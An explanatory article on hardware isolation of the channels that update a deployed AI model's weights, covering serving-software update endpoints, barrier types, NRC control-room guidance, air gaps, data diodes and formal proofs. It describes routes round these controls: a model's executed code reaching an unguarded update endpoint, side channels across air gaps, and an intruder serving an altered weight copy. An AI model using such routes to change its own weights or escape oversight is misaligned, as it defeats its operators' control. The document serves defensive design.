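# Hardware isolation of the channels that update a deployed AI system's weights

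## How a deployed system's weights are stored and changed

Hardware isolation of update channels means building an AI system so that the processor running a trained model has no physical means of changing that model. Authorised people can still install a new version, but only over a separate connection that no program on the running machine can operate. The approach is of interest because most of what such a system does depends on its weights, a large block of numbers, and anyone who can write to them can change the system's behaviour without altering the surrounding software.

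A neural network, the kind of program behind present AI systems, turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. In a language model the input is text, cut into short pieces (tokens), and the output is a score for each token that might come next. The weights are the stored numbers that enter those multiplications. A single layer of the network computes roughly

y = f(Wx)

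where x is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, W is the layer's own table of weights, and f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two models of the same design can run exactly the same code and differ only in W.

Training is the process that sets the weights. A training program runs the network on example text, measures the error L of its predictions, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower L, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

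W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W

with η a small step size. It does this over and over. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the description that accompanies the smallest model of the Llama 3.1 family, training that one model took 1.46 million hours of graphics-processor time, and the training text ran to about 15 trillion tokens.

Inference is running the finished network to produce outputs, which uses the first formula but not the second. The position paper *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) describes training as a one-time computation that produces a fixed file, and inference as a computation that recurs with every query. Meta likewise labels its release a "static model".

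### From the developer's file to the accelerator

The running example is the Llama model, which has 8 billion weights. Meta's instructions load each weight as a 16-bit (2-byte) number, so the weights occupy 16 GB. The real file is slightly larger. In NousResearch's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B*, a copy of Meta's release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the main file is 16.1 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) uses the same calculation to get 140 GB for a 70-billion-weight model, or 35 GB at 4 bits per weight.

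That copy also shows how soon companies other than the developer can become involved in distributing a model. Someone who downloads it relies on both Meta and NousResearch to supply the right 16 GB. The file is in Python's "pickle" format, which can carry instructions for the loading program along with the numbers.

The operator, whoever runs the model for its users, copies the weights from the file store to a disk at its end. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a data storage zone of local disks and shared storage services from a computing zone of servers with accelerators, which are graphics processors or similar chips that do the network's arithmetic. When the service starts, a serving program on one of those servers reads the file into host memory, the working memory of the server's main processor, and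 then copies it into the accelerator's own memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this as a single transfer at startup, after which the weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs.

So there are four places where the same 16 GB can sit, and different things can write to each.

| Place | What can write there | When a change reaches the running model |
|---|---|---|
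| Developer's file store | The developer's publishing accounts; the store's administrators | After the next download and load |
| Operator's disk | Any program with permission to change the file; administrators of the server or the storage service | At the next load |
| Host memory | The serving program; the operating system; devices with direct access to memory | Only if the copy to the accelerator is still to come |
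| Accelerator memory | Code that the serving program launches on the accelerator; the driver; other machines or accelerators with direct access | At the next token |

The last row describes the weight store, the memory that holds the weights the processor uses during inference. This memory is volatile, so a change there takes effect immediately but is lost when the power goes off. A change to the file on disk has no effect until the system restarts, but is then loaded at every restart. Protecting only one of the two still allows the weights to be changed through the other.

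### Why inference leaves the weights alone

To produce a token, the accelerator runs every layer and reads nearly all 16 GB of weights. Computing y = f(Wx) does not change W. The accelerator constantly writes each layer's output and the key-value cache to the same memory as the weights, but at other addresses. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the accelerator doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

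Jain and colleagues accordingly call accelerator memory a "stable, read-only store of model parameters" during serving. That is a fair description of how inference uses the memory. It is no description of the memory itself, which accepted 16 GB of writes when the service started and will accept them again. Software can mark a region as read-only, but software with enough privilege can remove the mark. (A few chips do hold their weights in wiring that the manufacturer fixes for good. They are rare, and the Llama model in a data centre does not run on one.)

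The weights stay constant in ordinary operation because the inference program contains no step that changes them, though another program on the same machine may well contain one.

### Channels that exist for changing weights

A write path is any physical route, intended or not, by which the contents of the weight store can change. An update channel is a write path that someone provided on purpose. A stray disturbance that turns a stored 0 into a 1 acts through a write path but not through an update channel.

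The simplest update channel is the weight file on disk. The operator puts a new file there and restarts the server, which loads the new weights. The service is down during the restart, which can be inconvenient for a large model.

Serving programs can replace a model's weights without a restart. In SGLang, an open-source serving program, the operator sends the running server a web request, `/update_weights_from_disk`, with the location of the new file. The server loads the new weights over the old ones and reports whether the update succeeded. The new model must have the same architecture and number of weights as the old one. By default, the server also empties the key-value cache, since the old weights produced its contents. SGLang has two other methods that don't write the new weights to disk. A training process on the same accelerators can hand them over directly, or separate training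 machines can broadcast them over a network. Comparing the file on disk with the developer's original would not reveal such an update.

The demand for this comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a serving program runs the model to produce answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training program shifts the weights towards answers that scored well. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Native RL APIs in vLLM* that the answers give more useful feedback when they come from the latest weights or a recent version, so the server needs new weights every training step or every few steps. vLLM, another open-source serving program, updates the weights in four stages: it opens a connection between trainer and server, announces an update, sends the weights in one or more batches, and closes the update. In a trial that Hao and colleagues report, 16 machines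 with eight accelerators each generated answers while another 16 trained the same model, and the system ran stably for more than 100 training steps.

Even a very large model can be updated quickly. Loading a model of about 1 TB, some sixty times the size of the Llama example, from disk takes several minutes, and LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) presents a direct machine-to-machine transfer that cuts this to seconds. The server can update without first finishing the answers it is generating. vLLM can pause them, load the new weights and resume where it left off. SGLang also updates only while no inference is in progress, but an answer can begin before the pause and end after it, so its tokens can come from two versions of the weights. The server then reports which version produced which tokens.

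Who can send such a request depends on settings. SGLang requires a separate administrator key for its update requests. The server refuses them if no such key is configured, and the ordinary key that lets customers use the model does not authorize them. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guidance for operators, lists `/update_weights` among the requests that need no key even when the operator has set one, and notes that an attacker who can reach the server could alter the model. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* adds that the operator must have switched on a development mode, which *Security* strongly warns against using in production. The two documents do not quite agree, because *Security* lists the update request outside its development-mode group. In either case, the safeguard is a setting plus whatever firewall the operator has put in front of the server.

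An operator may not be able to tell which weights a server is running. vLLM and SGLang both attach a version label to the weights, but both also accept a request that changes the label without changing the weights, so the label only records what someone entered. If an update fails halfway, vLLM leaves the model partly overwritten, and the server's health check still passes. SGLang's image-generation server reloads the original weights after a failed update.

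All these guards are software that runs on the same machine as the model or on one next to it. They may be enough to stop an outsider who lacks the key, but anyone who gains administrator rights on the server can bypass them by changing the settings.

An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a network's behaviour, is another channel. It is easy to overlook because it leaves the original weights unchanged. In the common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the server computes with W + BA instead of W, where B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of width 16 needs 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, which is under 1 per cent. This small size makes adapters quick to install. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes loading them into a running service from a local file, cloud storage or Hugging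 Face. vLLM also allows this once the operator has enabled it, but warns against using the feature in production outside an isolated and fully trusted environment.

Since the processor uses the adapter's numbers during inference, the memory that holds them is part of the weight store. A design that locked the 16 GB of base weights but left room for new adapters would still have an open update channel.

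### A small device for comparison

Many neural networks run outside data centres on microcontrollers, which are cheap single chips that combine a slow processor with a little memory. Suppose a doorbell uses a network of 50,000 8-bit weights to detect one spoken phrase. The weights take up 50 KB, 1/320,000 the size of the Llama model. They are usually stored as part of the firmware, the device's built-in software, in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The processor reads them directly from flash, so there are two copies instead of four, one in the manufacturer's firmware file and one in the flash. The flash is both the weight store and the permanent copy.

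Weights are typically updated through one of two channels. The first is a firmware update, in which the device receives a new image over a cable or radio link, and a small loader program erases the old contents and writes the new. On most such chips the device's own processor does the erasing and writing, so its instruction set and wiring are sufficient to alter the weights. A well-made loader first checks the manufacturer's signature on the image, but this check is also done in software. The second channel is a debug or programming port, a few metal contacts to which a technician attaches a probe. An outside computer can use the port to halt the processor and write to memory directly. Factories use it to install the first firmware, and many chips let the manufacturer disable it before sale.

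Unlike everything on the data-centre list, the port requires someone to be physically present with a cable. Servers have programming ports too, along with a small separate computer on the main board for remote administration, which Guo and Tomlinson treat as a source of threats in its own right. Few people can physically reach a server in a guarded building, but many can send data to it. The doorbell is easier to reach, since a stranger can unscrew it from the wall, but it may go for years without an update.

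### Who might change the weights

The developer trained the model and publishes new versions of it. The operator runs it and holds the administrator key. The developer and operator may be the same company. The operator's side is often split further because, as Jain and colleagues point out, many model providers rent their accelerators. These providers control the serving software, while a cloud company owns the machines it runs on.

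An intruder has no authority to read or change the weights and uses someone else's access or a flaw in the system. Jain and colleagues describe three positions from which an intruder might reach accelerator memory without breaking into the serving software: another customer's machine on the same network, another accelerator on the same high-speed links, and a probe on the hardware. They focus on theft, and the attacks they cite copy weights out. Being able to read memory doesn't imply being able to write to it, so these attacks are at most suggestive evidence that tampering is possible.

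The last party is the AI system itself. During inference, a language model produces scores for tokens and the serving program turns them into text, which cannot overwrite the weights by itself. The system could change its weights if something acts on that text. vLLM, for example, has an optional tool that runs code written by the model in a container. By default, the container has network access and may be able to reach internal services. If one of those services accepted unguarded requests to update the weights, the model's code could change them with a single network call.

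A key or a firewall rule allows or blocks each of these four based on what that one can prove or reach in software. A physical barrier removes the path from the processor to the means of writing the weights. Which of the four does the barrier stop?

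## What makes an update channel physically isolated

A physical barrier stops anyone who can act only through the system's processor, including an intruder who has broken in over a network and the AI system itself. It does not stop an operator or developer who has physical access to the machine and the right key.

An update channel is physically isolated if no program running on the processor could write weights through it. This must hold even if someone who knows the machine's whole design and every password on it can run any program, with the highest privileges, for as long as they like.

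This standard is strict, but it has to cover every possible program because nobody can predict which tiny fraction of them a server will run. A software guard depends on the other software around it, and a server runs far too much software for anyone to check it all. It is easier to check whether a wire connects two points, because an engineer can look at the circuit diagram and confirm it with a meter.

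"The processor" has to include every device the processor can take over. If a program on the main processor can load new firmware into the server's remote-administration computer, and that computer can write weights, then the main processor can write weights in two steps. To find everything the barrier must hold against, the engineer lists the main processor and the accelerators, adds every device whose software these can change, and repeats this for each added device until there are no more to add.

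Isolation also depends on whether the barrier is open or closed. Operators occasionally need to open the channel, so the test for isolation applies while it is closed. A machine is not isolated if someone has left its key in the update position, however good the switch is.

And a barrier passes or fails for one channel at a time. Pulling the programming cable out of the doorbell closes the port but leaves the firmware update open. The weights are isolated only if every update channel passes. (Unintended write paths are outside the test altogether.)

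### Eight barriers under the test

| Barrier | What decides whether a write goes through | If the processor runs arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| File permission | The operating system | Fails |
| Signature check in software | The program that loads the weights | Fails |
| Write-protect pin driven by the processor | A voltage that the processor sets | Fails |
| Key switch read by firmware | A program that looks at the switch | Fails |
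| Write-protect jumper | A metal link on the circuit board | Holds, if the pin covers all the weights |
| Key switch that opens the circuit | The position of metal contacts | Holds while the contacts are apart |
| Unplugged cable | The absence of a conductor | Holds, if there is no radio link or other cable |
| Mask ROM | Wiring fixed at manufacture | Holds, but there is no update channel either |

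A file permission is the operating system's record of which accounts may change a file. The operating system checks this record each time a program tries to write to the file. Code with the operating system's privileges can edit the record or bypass the check by sending write commands directly to the disk.

A signature check is hard to fool but easy to bypass. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weight file and signs it with a secret key, and the loading program uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits the file. Running arbitrary code on the server does not help anyone forge a signature, because the secret key is stored elsewhere. But a program that can write directly to the weight store does not need a signature, because it can bypass the loader.

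A stronger version moves the check to a separate chip. Only this chip can write to the store, and the processor cannot alter the chip's software. Arbitrary code on the processor then cannot install its own weights, but it can still have the chip install any version the developer has ever signed, including an old one with a known fault, unless the chip also blocks rollbacks. Because the processor can still operate the channel, the channel is not physically isolated under the definition used here. In practice, such a chip may still give better protection than a jumper that a technician forgot to put back.

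Many memory chips have a write-protect pin, a metal contact that makes the chip's circuitry block writes while the voltage on the pin is low. This isolates the chip from software only if software cannot control the voltage. If the board connects the pin to one of the processor's outputs, a single instruction can raise the voltage and allow writes. If a jumper, which is a small removable metal link, connects the pin to ground instead, no program can change the voltage, and anyone installing an update has to open the case and move the jumper.

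Even a write-protect jumper needs checking, because on many flash chips the pin protects only a settings register that lists the blocks the chip must not overwrite. If that list was empty when the jumper was fitted, every block can still be overwritten. A jumper on the Llama server's disk also doesn't protect the working copy of the weights in accelerator memory.

Key switches come in two types that can look identical from the front. The first type puts a voltage on an input, and the firmware reads that input to determine whether to accept new contents. An attacker who can run arbitrary code on the device can ignore the reading. The second type carries the signal needed for an update through its own contacts, so turning the key to separate them stops the signal from passing.

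A buyer cannot tell from the word "hardwired" whether a channel is physically disconnected or switched off through software. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Safety View*, a brochure for industrial safety systems, uses the word for both when describing how plants switch off sensors for maintenance. Its hardwired methods include switches handled by the application program and electrical disconnection of sensors from the controller. Only disconnection would remain effective if arbitrary code ran on the controller.

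Other fields also require physical isolation. One US defence rule covers switches that let one keyboard and screen serve several computers, some of them on a classified network. Many of these switches respond to "hot keys", which are key combinations that software interprets. According to STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025), a copy of the rule, only physical switching can assure that no information passes between the computers. The rule exempts software that is part of an approved product for linking networks with different classification levels, so the authority behind it does trust some software after close examination. In electrical maintenance, workers must make sure that nobody can start a machine while they are working on it. Sanford Lab's *Lockout Tagout Standard* (2024) defines an isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release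 of energy, such as a hand-operated circuit breaker or disconnect switch.

The same standard uses the term "continuous positive control" when the worker keeps the plug in a hand or a pocket. An unplugged cable is the easiest barrier to inspect, because anyone can see that it is unplugged, but somebody has to unplug it every time. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, introduces an episode of its podcast on the relevant clause of IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in process plants. He says many users of off-the-shelf controllers are shocked to learn that they may not leave the engineering interface plugged in while the plant is running. This is one consultant's impression, not a survey, but it suggests that users usually leave the cable in.

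Mask ROM holds its contents in the chip's own wiring. It passes the test more completely than any switch, because even an operator who has every key cannot rewrite it. Each new version of the weights therefore requires a new chip. The isolation holds only if the processor reads the weights directly from the mask ROM during inference. If a startup program copies them into ordinary memory, that memory becomes the weight store, and the processor can write to it.

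### How the US nuclear regulator words it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has drawn an unusually precise distinction between hardware and software disconnection. A reactor has several redundant safety divisions, each with its own equipment that can act if something goes wrong. Newer control rooms replace the older panels of gauges and switches with computer workstations. A fault or mistake at a workstation connected to every division could disrupt all of them at once.

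NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2007) was the agency's first guidance on the problem, under the number Interim Staff Guidance 04. The wording that matters here is in the revision, NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2009). Its tenth position on communication between divisions begins with software: hardwired interlocks, or the physical disconnection of maintenance and monitoring equipment, should prevent changes to a safety division's software while the division is in operation. It then turns to workstations, which should be physically unable to make changes in more than one division at a time. For this restriction NRC staff accept three arrangements:

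- someone physically disconnects the cable;
- a keylock switch physically opens the data circuit;
- a keylock switch interrupts the connection through hardwired logic, meaning circuitry such as an AND gate that uses no software or firmware.

The passage continues, "Provisions that rely on software to effect the disconnection are not acceptable." Software may still log the switch's position or help the rest of the system handle the open circuit.

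The three arrangements belong to the rule about one division at a time, while the rule about software changes mentions only interlocks and disconnection in general. The workstation may change setpoints, constants and other parameters while the division is running. For these changes, a separate communications processor must receive the message and put it in shared memory, where the safety processor reads it. The safety processor uses only data of a predefined form from fixed locations, and no message may make it run a different sequence of instructions.

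If a designer of AI hardware borrowed these rules, it would make more sense to put weights under the stricter rule for software, because weights do most of what software does in a reactor's safety system. A literal reading would instead allow the workstation to change them during operation, since weights are numbers and are called "parameters" in machine learning.

The threat also comes from a different direction. The guidance protects a safety processor from equipment outside its division, and NRC staff want that protection to survive any malfunction, design error or software corruption in that equipment. This is close to applying the arbitrary-code test to the workstation. A barrier that isolates an AI system's weights must also hold no matter what the processor inside it does.

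The NRC lists Interim Staff Guidance 04 as closed because it incorporated the guidance into Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4, in July 2023. NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the official notice of that revision, explains that the guide endorses, with some exceptions, a 2016 standard of the engineering association IEEE, and that plant operators do not have to comply with the guide's positions. In the draft that the NRC released for comment that spring, the staff's own guidance omits the passage about keylock switches and AND gates and relies on the IEEE standard for control of access. It keeps a narrower rule against sending instructions to the safety processor, which covers instructions that could adversely affect how the processor works. The 2009 text is therefore good evidence of what NRC staff thought adequate,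 but it is not a current requirement, because it was never binding and the agency has since replaced it.

The NRC wrote these rules with accidents in mind, not a clever opponent. The NRC draft's control of access covers only acts without malice, and it leaves cyberattacks to a separate regulation. A companion document for fuel plants, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Safety Applications at Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2010), which the agency still lists as active, also addresses accidents, such as unintentional use of a superseded version of the software. If NRC staff did not trust software to keep a line disconnected against mistakes, there is even less reason to trust it against an intruder. This is engineering judgment, though, and the guidance reports no comparison of how often the two kinds of disconnection fail.

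### The AND gate, step by step

An AND gate is a circuit of a few transistors with two inputs and one output, and the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Let K be the input from the key switch and R a request to write. The output is

W = K AND R

and W goes to the write-enable line of the weight store, which has to be at 1 before the store will accept anything.

| K (key) | R (request) | W (write enabled) |
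|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the key in the locked position, the contacts of the switch hold K at 0. If a program sends the requests 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the store receives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. When someone turns the key, K becomes 1 and the same requests arrive unchanged. A program can affect only R, and while K is 0, R has no effect on W. This reasoning covers every program, including those not yet written, which testing cannot do.

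If the key switch is replaced with a bit in a register that software can set, the gate and its table don't change, but a program can open the channel with two instructions, one to set the bit to 1 and one to send the request. A relay, which is a switch moved by an electromagnet, has the same weakness if one of the processor's outputs powers the magnet. The relay physically separates two pieces of metal, but the processor can bring them together again. Because a physical gap in the circuit is not enough if software can close it, the NRC staff's ban concerns what operates the disconnection.

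Some hardware has a lock that falls between these cases. Software can set the lock bit but cannot clear it until the next restart. The startup program loads the weights and sets the bit, so code that runs later cannot write to the weight store. That code may still be able to restart the machine, so the lock passes the test only if the processor cannot alter the startup program or the file from which it loads the weights. A file on an ordinary disk fails this condition, because code could change the file and then restart the machine to load the new weights.

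The gate also has to control the write-enable line of the store itself. In the NRC staff's example, the gate interrupts the line from the workstation. In an AI system, the processor may have its own write line to the store, which a gate on the update station's cable would not interrupt.

On an ordinary accelerator, the key-value cache shares its memory with the weights, so locking the whole memory would stop the service. The weights would need their own memory, or at least a section with its own write line. Accelerator memory is also volatile, so someone would have to turn the key after every power cut.

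### Encryption, attestation and signatures

The US standards institute NIST treats isolation separately from other protections that people often mention alongside it. For maintenance over a network, its catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *MA-4*, has separate entries for separating communication paths, for cryptographic protection and for verifying that a session has disconnected. The entry on separation accepts either physical or logical separation. Logical separation usually depends on software settings, so an organisation can satisfy the entry with an arrangement that arbitrary code would defeat.

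Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects the weights well against theft, but it does not prevent writing, because the processor needs the weights in usable form to run the model, and arbitrary code running on the processor can change them at that point. Even a program without the key can ruin the model by overwriting the encrypted weights with random bytes, although it cannot choose how the model then behaves.

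Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that identifies the software or weights it has loaded. A remote customer or inspector can compare the report with the version they expected and refuse to proceed if the two differ. Attestation does not close the update channel, and a change made after one measurement will not show until the next. It does let outsiders check which model is loaded, which isolation alone cannot do, because a locked store or a jumper protects whatever weights are present, whether or not they are the right ones.

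A machine that requires signed updates accepts a file only if it has a valid signature from an authorised key, which shows who approved it. Isolation controls when and by what route any file, signed or not, can reach the machine. A careful design would use both. Signing procedures are best covered together with the question of who holds the keys.

### Air gaps and data diodes

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a machine and the outside world, which keeps outsiders from reaching its processor. Physical isolation of the weights prevents the processor itself from changing them, no matter who controls it. A system can have either one without the other. The Llama server would fail the isolation test even if it were disconnected from every network and locked in a room, because the serving program could still overwrite accelerator memory. A doorbell that ran its neural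 network directly from mask ROM would pass even if it were online all day.

Data can also leak across an air gap. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects demonstrations. In one, researchers sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 cm of concrete using only the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips. In another, software sent about 1,000 bits per second over the mains cable by varying a processor's power consumption. These methods carry information out of a machine. To change weights, a signal would have to come in, and something inside would have to receive it and perform the write. If the weight store is isolated, a processor that received a covert message to change the weights would be no more able to do so than if the instruction came in an ordinary prompt.

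A data diode is a link that carries signals in only one direction, such as a glass fibre with a lamp at one end and a light sensor at the other. Its effect on the weights depends on which way it points.

If the diode points inwards, from the update station to the AI system, it can deliver updates, but the system cannot send anything back. The system therefore cannot attack the station over that link or confirm that an update arrived intact. However, anyone who controls the station can send new weights at any time. The arrangement passes the arbitrary-code test if the link ends at a separate write port on the weight store that the processor cannot reach. It fails if the link ends at the processor, which then writes the weights to its own memory, because the processor could write other weights instead.

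An outward diode lets the system send results or logs but lets nothing in, so neither updates nor prompts can arrive over that link. A system serving customers therefore needs some other way to receive prompts. The NRC draft mentions a one-way hardware device as an acceptable way to keep safety equipment from offering intruders an electronic path, and this suits a safety system that only has to report its readings. Several data-centre designs for AI also use diodes. In each case, whether the diode isolates the update channel depends on its direction and on what is at the receiving end.

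### Why a slow link is not isolation

If complete separation is expensive, a designer may be tempted to make the channel very slow instead. MIRI makes a case for this in a different setting. There a government owns a data centre, foreign inspectors monitor it under a treaty, and the inspectors want to catch any smuggling of data past their monitors. Blocking every last bit would cost a great deal. Metal enclosures and radio jamming can reduce what gets through, following the Shannon–Hartley formula for the greatest possible data rate C:

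C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the width of the frequency band, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. To limit a 1-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second, the inspectors have to keep the signal's power below roughly a millionth of the noise's. Under this formula, the rate falls as the signal weakens but reaches zero only when there is no signal.

Inspectors can tolerate a channel that carries a few kilobits per second, because a large model would take years to pass through it. The transfer time in seconds is t = 8S/R, where S is the model's size in bytes and R is the rate in bits per second. A model of 70 billion weights at one byte each is 70 GB, or 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, transferring it would take 112 million seconds, or about 3.5 years.

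Changing a model's behaviour does not require sending the whole model, however. The same arithmetic gives very different answers for smaller changes.

| What someone sends | Size | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of a 70-billion-weight model, 1 byte each | 70 GB | About 3.5 years |
| All weights of the Llama example | 16 GB | About 10 months |
| An adapter | 40 MB | About 18 hours |
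| An adapter of width 16 for a single 4,096 by 4,096 table | 262 KB | About 7 minutes |
| The doorbell's whole network | 50 KB | 80 seconds |
| The position and new value of one Llama weight | 49 bits | A hundredth of a second |

At 2 bytes per number, 40 MB holds 20 million numbers, enough for about 150 tables of that size. So a limit that would delay a thief for years would delay the installation of a new adapter by less than a day. The limit does give anyone watching the link time to notice a long transfer. It makes no difference under the arbitrary-code test, because a program that can write one weight in a hundredth of a second can go on to write the next.

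## What isolation guarantees, and what can change while the weights stay fixed

A barrier that passes the arbitrary-code test closes one update channel. People who rely on isolation usually want a broader conclusion: that the weights change only when an authorised party decides to change them, and only in the way that party decides. Four premises together support it:

1. The designer knows every write path to the weight store.
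2. Something that the processor cannot operate interrupts each of those paths.
3. No fault alters the stored weights.
4. Nothing the system emits leads the people who control the channel to write what the system selects.

The first three premises determine when the weights can change. While the channel is closed, a change would have to come through a path the designer missed, a path the processor can reopen, or a fault such as a bit flip. The fourth determines who chooses the new weights. If an operator asks the running model which of two new versions to install and follows its advice without checking, the model has chosen the weights, even though the operator opened the channel.

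The fourth premise rules out only outputs that determine what the new weights are. It cannot rule out all influence on updates, because the manufacturer should retrain a doorbell that keeps missing its phrase, and the doorbell's outputs will then have caused an update. Training feedback makes it hard to distinguish outputs that determine the new weights from outputs that only prompt an update.

### The formal property

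Let W(t) be the contents of the weight store at time t, and suppose the channel stays closed from t₀ to t₁. If the designer knows every path, the processor can open none of them, and no fault occurs, then

W(t₁) = W(t₀)

for every program the processor may run and every input it may receive.

If no single instruction can alter the store, no program can, however long or clever, because each step leaves the contents unchanged. The engineer therefore only has to examine what a single instruction can do, which the chip's design determines.

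Engineers have carried out proofs of this kind for small devices. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2022), in *CASU*, protect the software of microcontrollers like the one in the doorbell. They add a small circuit that runs beside the processor and watches its signals. The circuit's main rule is

(write to protected memory) AND (current instruction is outside the trusted updater) → reset

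so an illegal write restarts the device. They formally verified the circuit, and it keeps the software unchanged between one authorised update and the next.

Under their definition, an address counts as written if either the processor or the direct memory access controller writes to it. The controller is a helper circuit that moves data without the processor. If the definition had left out the controller, their proof about the processor would still have been correct, but malware could have told the controller to overwrite the software. A proof covers only the paths that its author put into the model, and some paths are less obvious than this one. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020), which proves that application programs cannot modify protected memory, also has to rule out indirect changes through the cache, which keeps temporary copies of memory contents and may write them back later.

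These proofs do not cover physical faults. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude both hardware faults and reprogramming over a cable. Their system builds on the one described in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018), which likewise assumes that nobody attacks the hardware when it guarantees that code in read-only memory stays unaltered.

CASU's updater runs on the device's own processor and accepts any update with a valid authentication code, so CASU is not physically isolated in the sense used here. The same form of proof can still be used for a key switch, where the rule would be that no write reaches the store while the contacts are apart.

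### Fixed weights that still cause trouble

Hardware isolation protects whatever weights are installed, even if they are bad. If training left a flaw in the model, or someone swapped the file before installation, isolation only slows the repair.

Such flaws can arise without anyone intending them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after self-training, in which a model learns from tasks it generates for itself. Every self-trained model scored worse on safety tests afterwards, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A further round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before self-training. If an operator installed the self-trained version and then locked the weight store, the lock would preserve the less safe model.

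The property also permits reading the weights, which inference requires. The rules that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues verified restrict writing and execution but not reading. Anyone who controls the processor can therefore copy the weights, and the lock does not protect the copy.

Suppose the Llama server keeps its 16 GB of weights in a locked store, all four premises are true, and an intruder takes over the serving program. The intruder copies the weights to a rented machine, which takes a little over two minutes over a 1-gigabit connection, and loads them there with an adapter that makes the model recommend a particular company's products. The intruder then changes the serving program to forward each customer's prompt to the rented machine and return its answer. Customers now use an altered model, even though an inspector who reads out the locked store will find every bit correct.

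The intruder may not need other hardware to run the altered copy. A server with 16 GB of ordinary memory to spare could hold it, and a general-purpose accelerator will multiply by whatever numbers a program gives it. That spare memory would then be the weight store, and the processor can write to it freely. So the premise about write paths has to cover every memory from which the machine could run a model. CASU's rule against executing code from outside the protected region would not help, since weights are data and an approved program can read data from anywhere. Closing this gap takes a processor whose arithmetic circuits accept weights only from the locked store, or one with no room for a second set of weights.

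### Why fixed weights do not fix behaviour

Locking a model's weights after testing guarantees that its behaviour will stay as tested only under a fifth premise, that behaviour depends on the weights alone. This premise is false for language models, so the useful question is how much their behaviour depends on other things.

The output can be written as

y = F(W, s, x)

where x is the current request and s is everything else that the program feeds into the network, such as the earlier conversation, saved notes, retrieved documents and adapters. Locking W fixes the function F(W, ·, ·). Testers tried some combinations of s and x. If they repeat those tests on the locked model they should get the same results, apart from the randomness with which the program picks tokens. A combination that they never tried may produce something they never saw.

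In theory, a fixed function of this kind can contain almost anything. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compute any computable function given the right prompt. In the paper's construction, the prompt holds a program for a simple machine with two tapes, and the network executes the program by writing out its steps as tokens. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) has a related result in which the prompt contains the weights of a second, "virtual" network, which the fixed network imitates.

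Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer by hand and assumed exact arithmetic. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) used a trained model with 540 billion weights and connected it to an external memory that it could read and write. He showed that suitable prompts made the model simulate a universal computer without any change to its weights. Without external memory, a deterministic model with inputs of limited length has only finitely many possible states, so it is much less powerful than a universal computer. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that Schuurmans's demonstration also needed outside software to pass text between the model and the memory.

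These results make a language model with locked weights seem rather like an ordinary processor, which has fixed wiring but can run different programs. They do not show that a short, ordinary prompt can produce arbitrary behaviour in a carefully trained model, and how much behaviour shifts in practice has to be measured.

### Context as an implicit change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact account of one way in which context acts like a weight change. A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes a list of numbers to a small network, which begins by multiplying the list by a table of weights W. Let a be the list for some token when there is no context, and a_C the list for the same token when the context C comes before it. With the context, the small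 network starts from W·a_C. Dherin and colleagues look for a change to W that would give the same result without the context:

(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

Many changes would do. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is the list a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The formula multiplies a column by a row, so ΔW has the same form as a LoRA adapter of width 1. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, 8,192 numbers describe it completely.

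A case with two numbers per list shows how it works. Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1).

- Without context the attention layer passes on a = (1, 1), and W turns this into (3, 1).
- With context it passes on a_C = (3, 1), and W turns this into (5, 1).
- The difference a_C − a is (2, 0), which W leaves as (2, 0), and ‖a‖² is 2. So ΔW has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0).
- The changed table W + ΔW has the rows (2, 3) and (0, 1). It turns the original list (1, 1) into (5, 1), just as the context did.

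Some inputs give the same output after the change. For example, the list (1, −1), which is at right angles to a, becomes (−1, −1) under both the old and new tables.

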